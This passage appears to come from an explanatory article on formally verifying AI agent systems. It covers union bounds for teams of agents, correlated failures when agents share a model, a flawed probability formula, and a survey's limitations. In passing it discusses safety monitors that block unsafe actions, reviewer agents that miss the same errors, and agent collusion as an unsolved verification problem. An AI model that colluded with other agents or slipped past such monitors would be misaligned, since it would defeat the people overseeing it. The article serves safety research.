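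The *union bound*, the simplest way to combine the probabilities, also works for a team of agents. Suppose that ten agents each fail with probability 0.01 and that the task succeeds exactly when none of them fails. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the ten probabilities, 0.10, so the team succeeds with probability at least 0.90. If the failures are independent, the probability of success is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904.

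Agents that use the same language model may fail on the same inputs, so their failures may not be independent. The team succeeds with probability 0.99 if all ten agents always fail together, and with probability exactly 0.90 if no two ever do. The union bound covers both cases because it adds the agents' individual failure probabilities and requires no assumption about how the failures overlap.

A shared model does more harm when agents are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a dangerous error with probability 0.01. All three miss it once in a million cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in a hundred if they always miss the same errors.

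The union bound also requires the correct failure probability for each agent. An agent that fails 1% of the time when tested alone may fail more often when it receives another agent's mistaken messages. And if ten agents share a model and a new kind of attack raises its failure rate to 10%, the lower bound on the probability that none of them fails drops to zero.

Bensalem and colleagues print four formulas for their three layers. The first is the union bound. The second adds the probabilities that two layers fail together, and it is wrong as a lower bound. Suppose that all three layers fail together with probability 0.1 and never fail otherwise:

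```
Union bound:       0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2   =  0.7
Second formula:    0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 =  1.0
True probability:                           0.9
```

With the second formula, a system that fails one time in ten would count as perfectly safe. The formula is wrong when all three layers can fail together, which is a particular danger if they share a language model. Adding only two of the three joint probabilities gives a valid bound, here 0.9. The fourth formula is also correct. It multiplies the probability that the user layer works by the probability that the operational layer works given that the user layer did, and then by the probability that the functional layer works given that both others did, which here gives 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9.

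Estimating these probabilities is difficult because each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, and the estimates must be redone when the language model changes. The architecture also covers only single agents. Its user layer checks whether a person authorised a request, but not whether a message from another agent can be trusted. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person, but they do not specify its design.

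### The state of the evidence

All these proofs start from a formal property that somebody has to translate from ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues identify this translation as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, 96.1% of the planning problems that GPT-4o wrote in a formal language had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model trained specially for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, and the benchmark used a planning language instead of temporal logic. Mistranslation is a danger in any formal language, though, because a checker that receives a valid formula with the wrong meaning can report that an unsafe system has passed.

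Blocking unsafe actions also does not ensure that agents complete their tasks safely. In one cited study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

The survey lists verifying multi-agent systems as an open problem, because checking each agent separately can't capture collusion, failures that spread, or misplaced trust. A compositional proof can cover such interactions if its assumptions describe them, as the proof about shared budgets does, but someone must identify them first. The survey also describes two multi-agent systems, for disaster response and wildfire monitoring, whose designers relied on a controlled order of execution and strict message formats. They tested the systems but did not prove them correct. None of the approaches in the survey is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the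 intended meaning and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

Dantas and colleagues report weaknesses in their survey. They searched six databases in May 2026, and one person chose the 38 studies from 71 records without keeping the individual screening decisions. In September, three of them screened the results of a repeated search. They agreed closely, but the new search found only 13 of the 38 studies. All three rejected the same three of those 13 and accepted 11 studies that the survey doesn't include, ten of which had been available before the original search.

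The survey rated 12 of its 38 studies, including AgentVerify, as having a high risk of bias. It gave two of its nine main claims a moderate certainty rating and the other seven the lowest rating, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.
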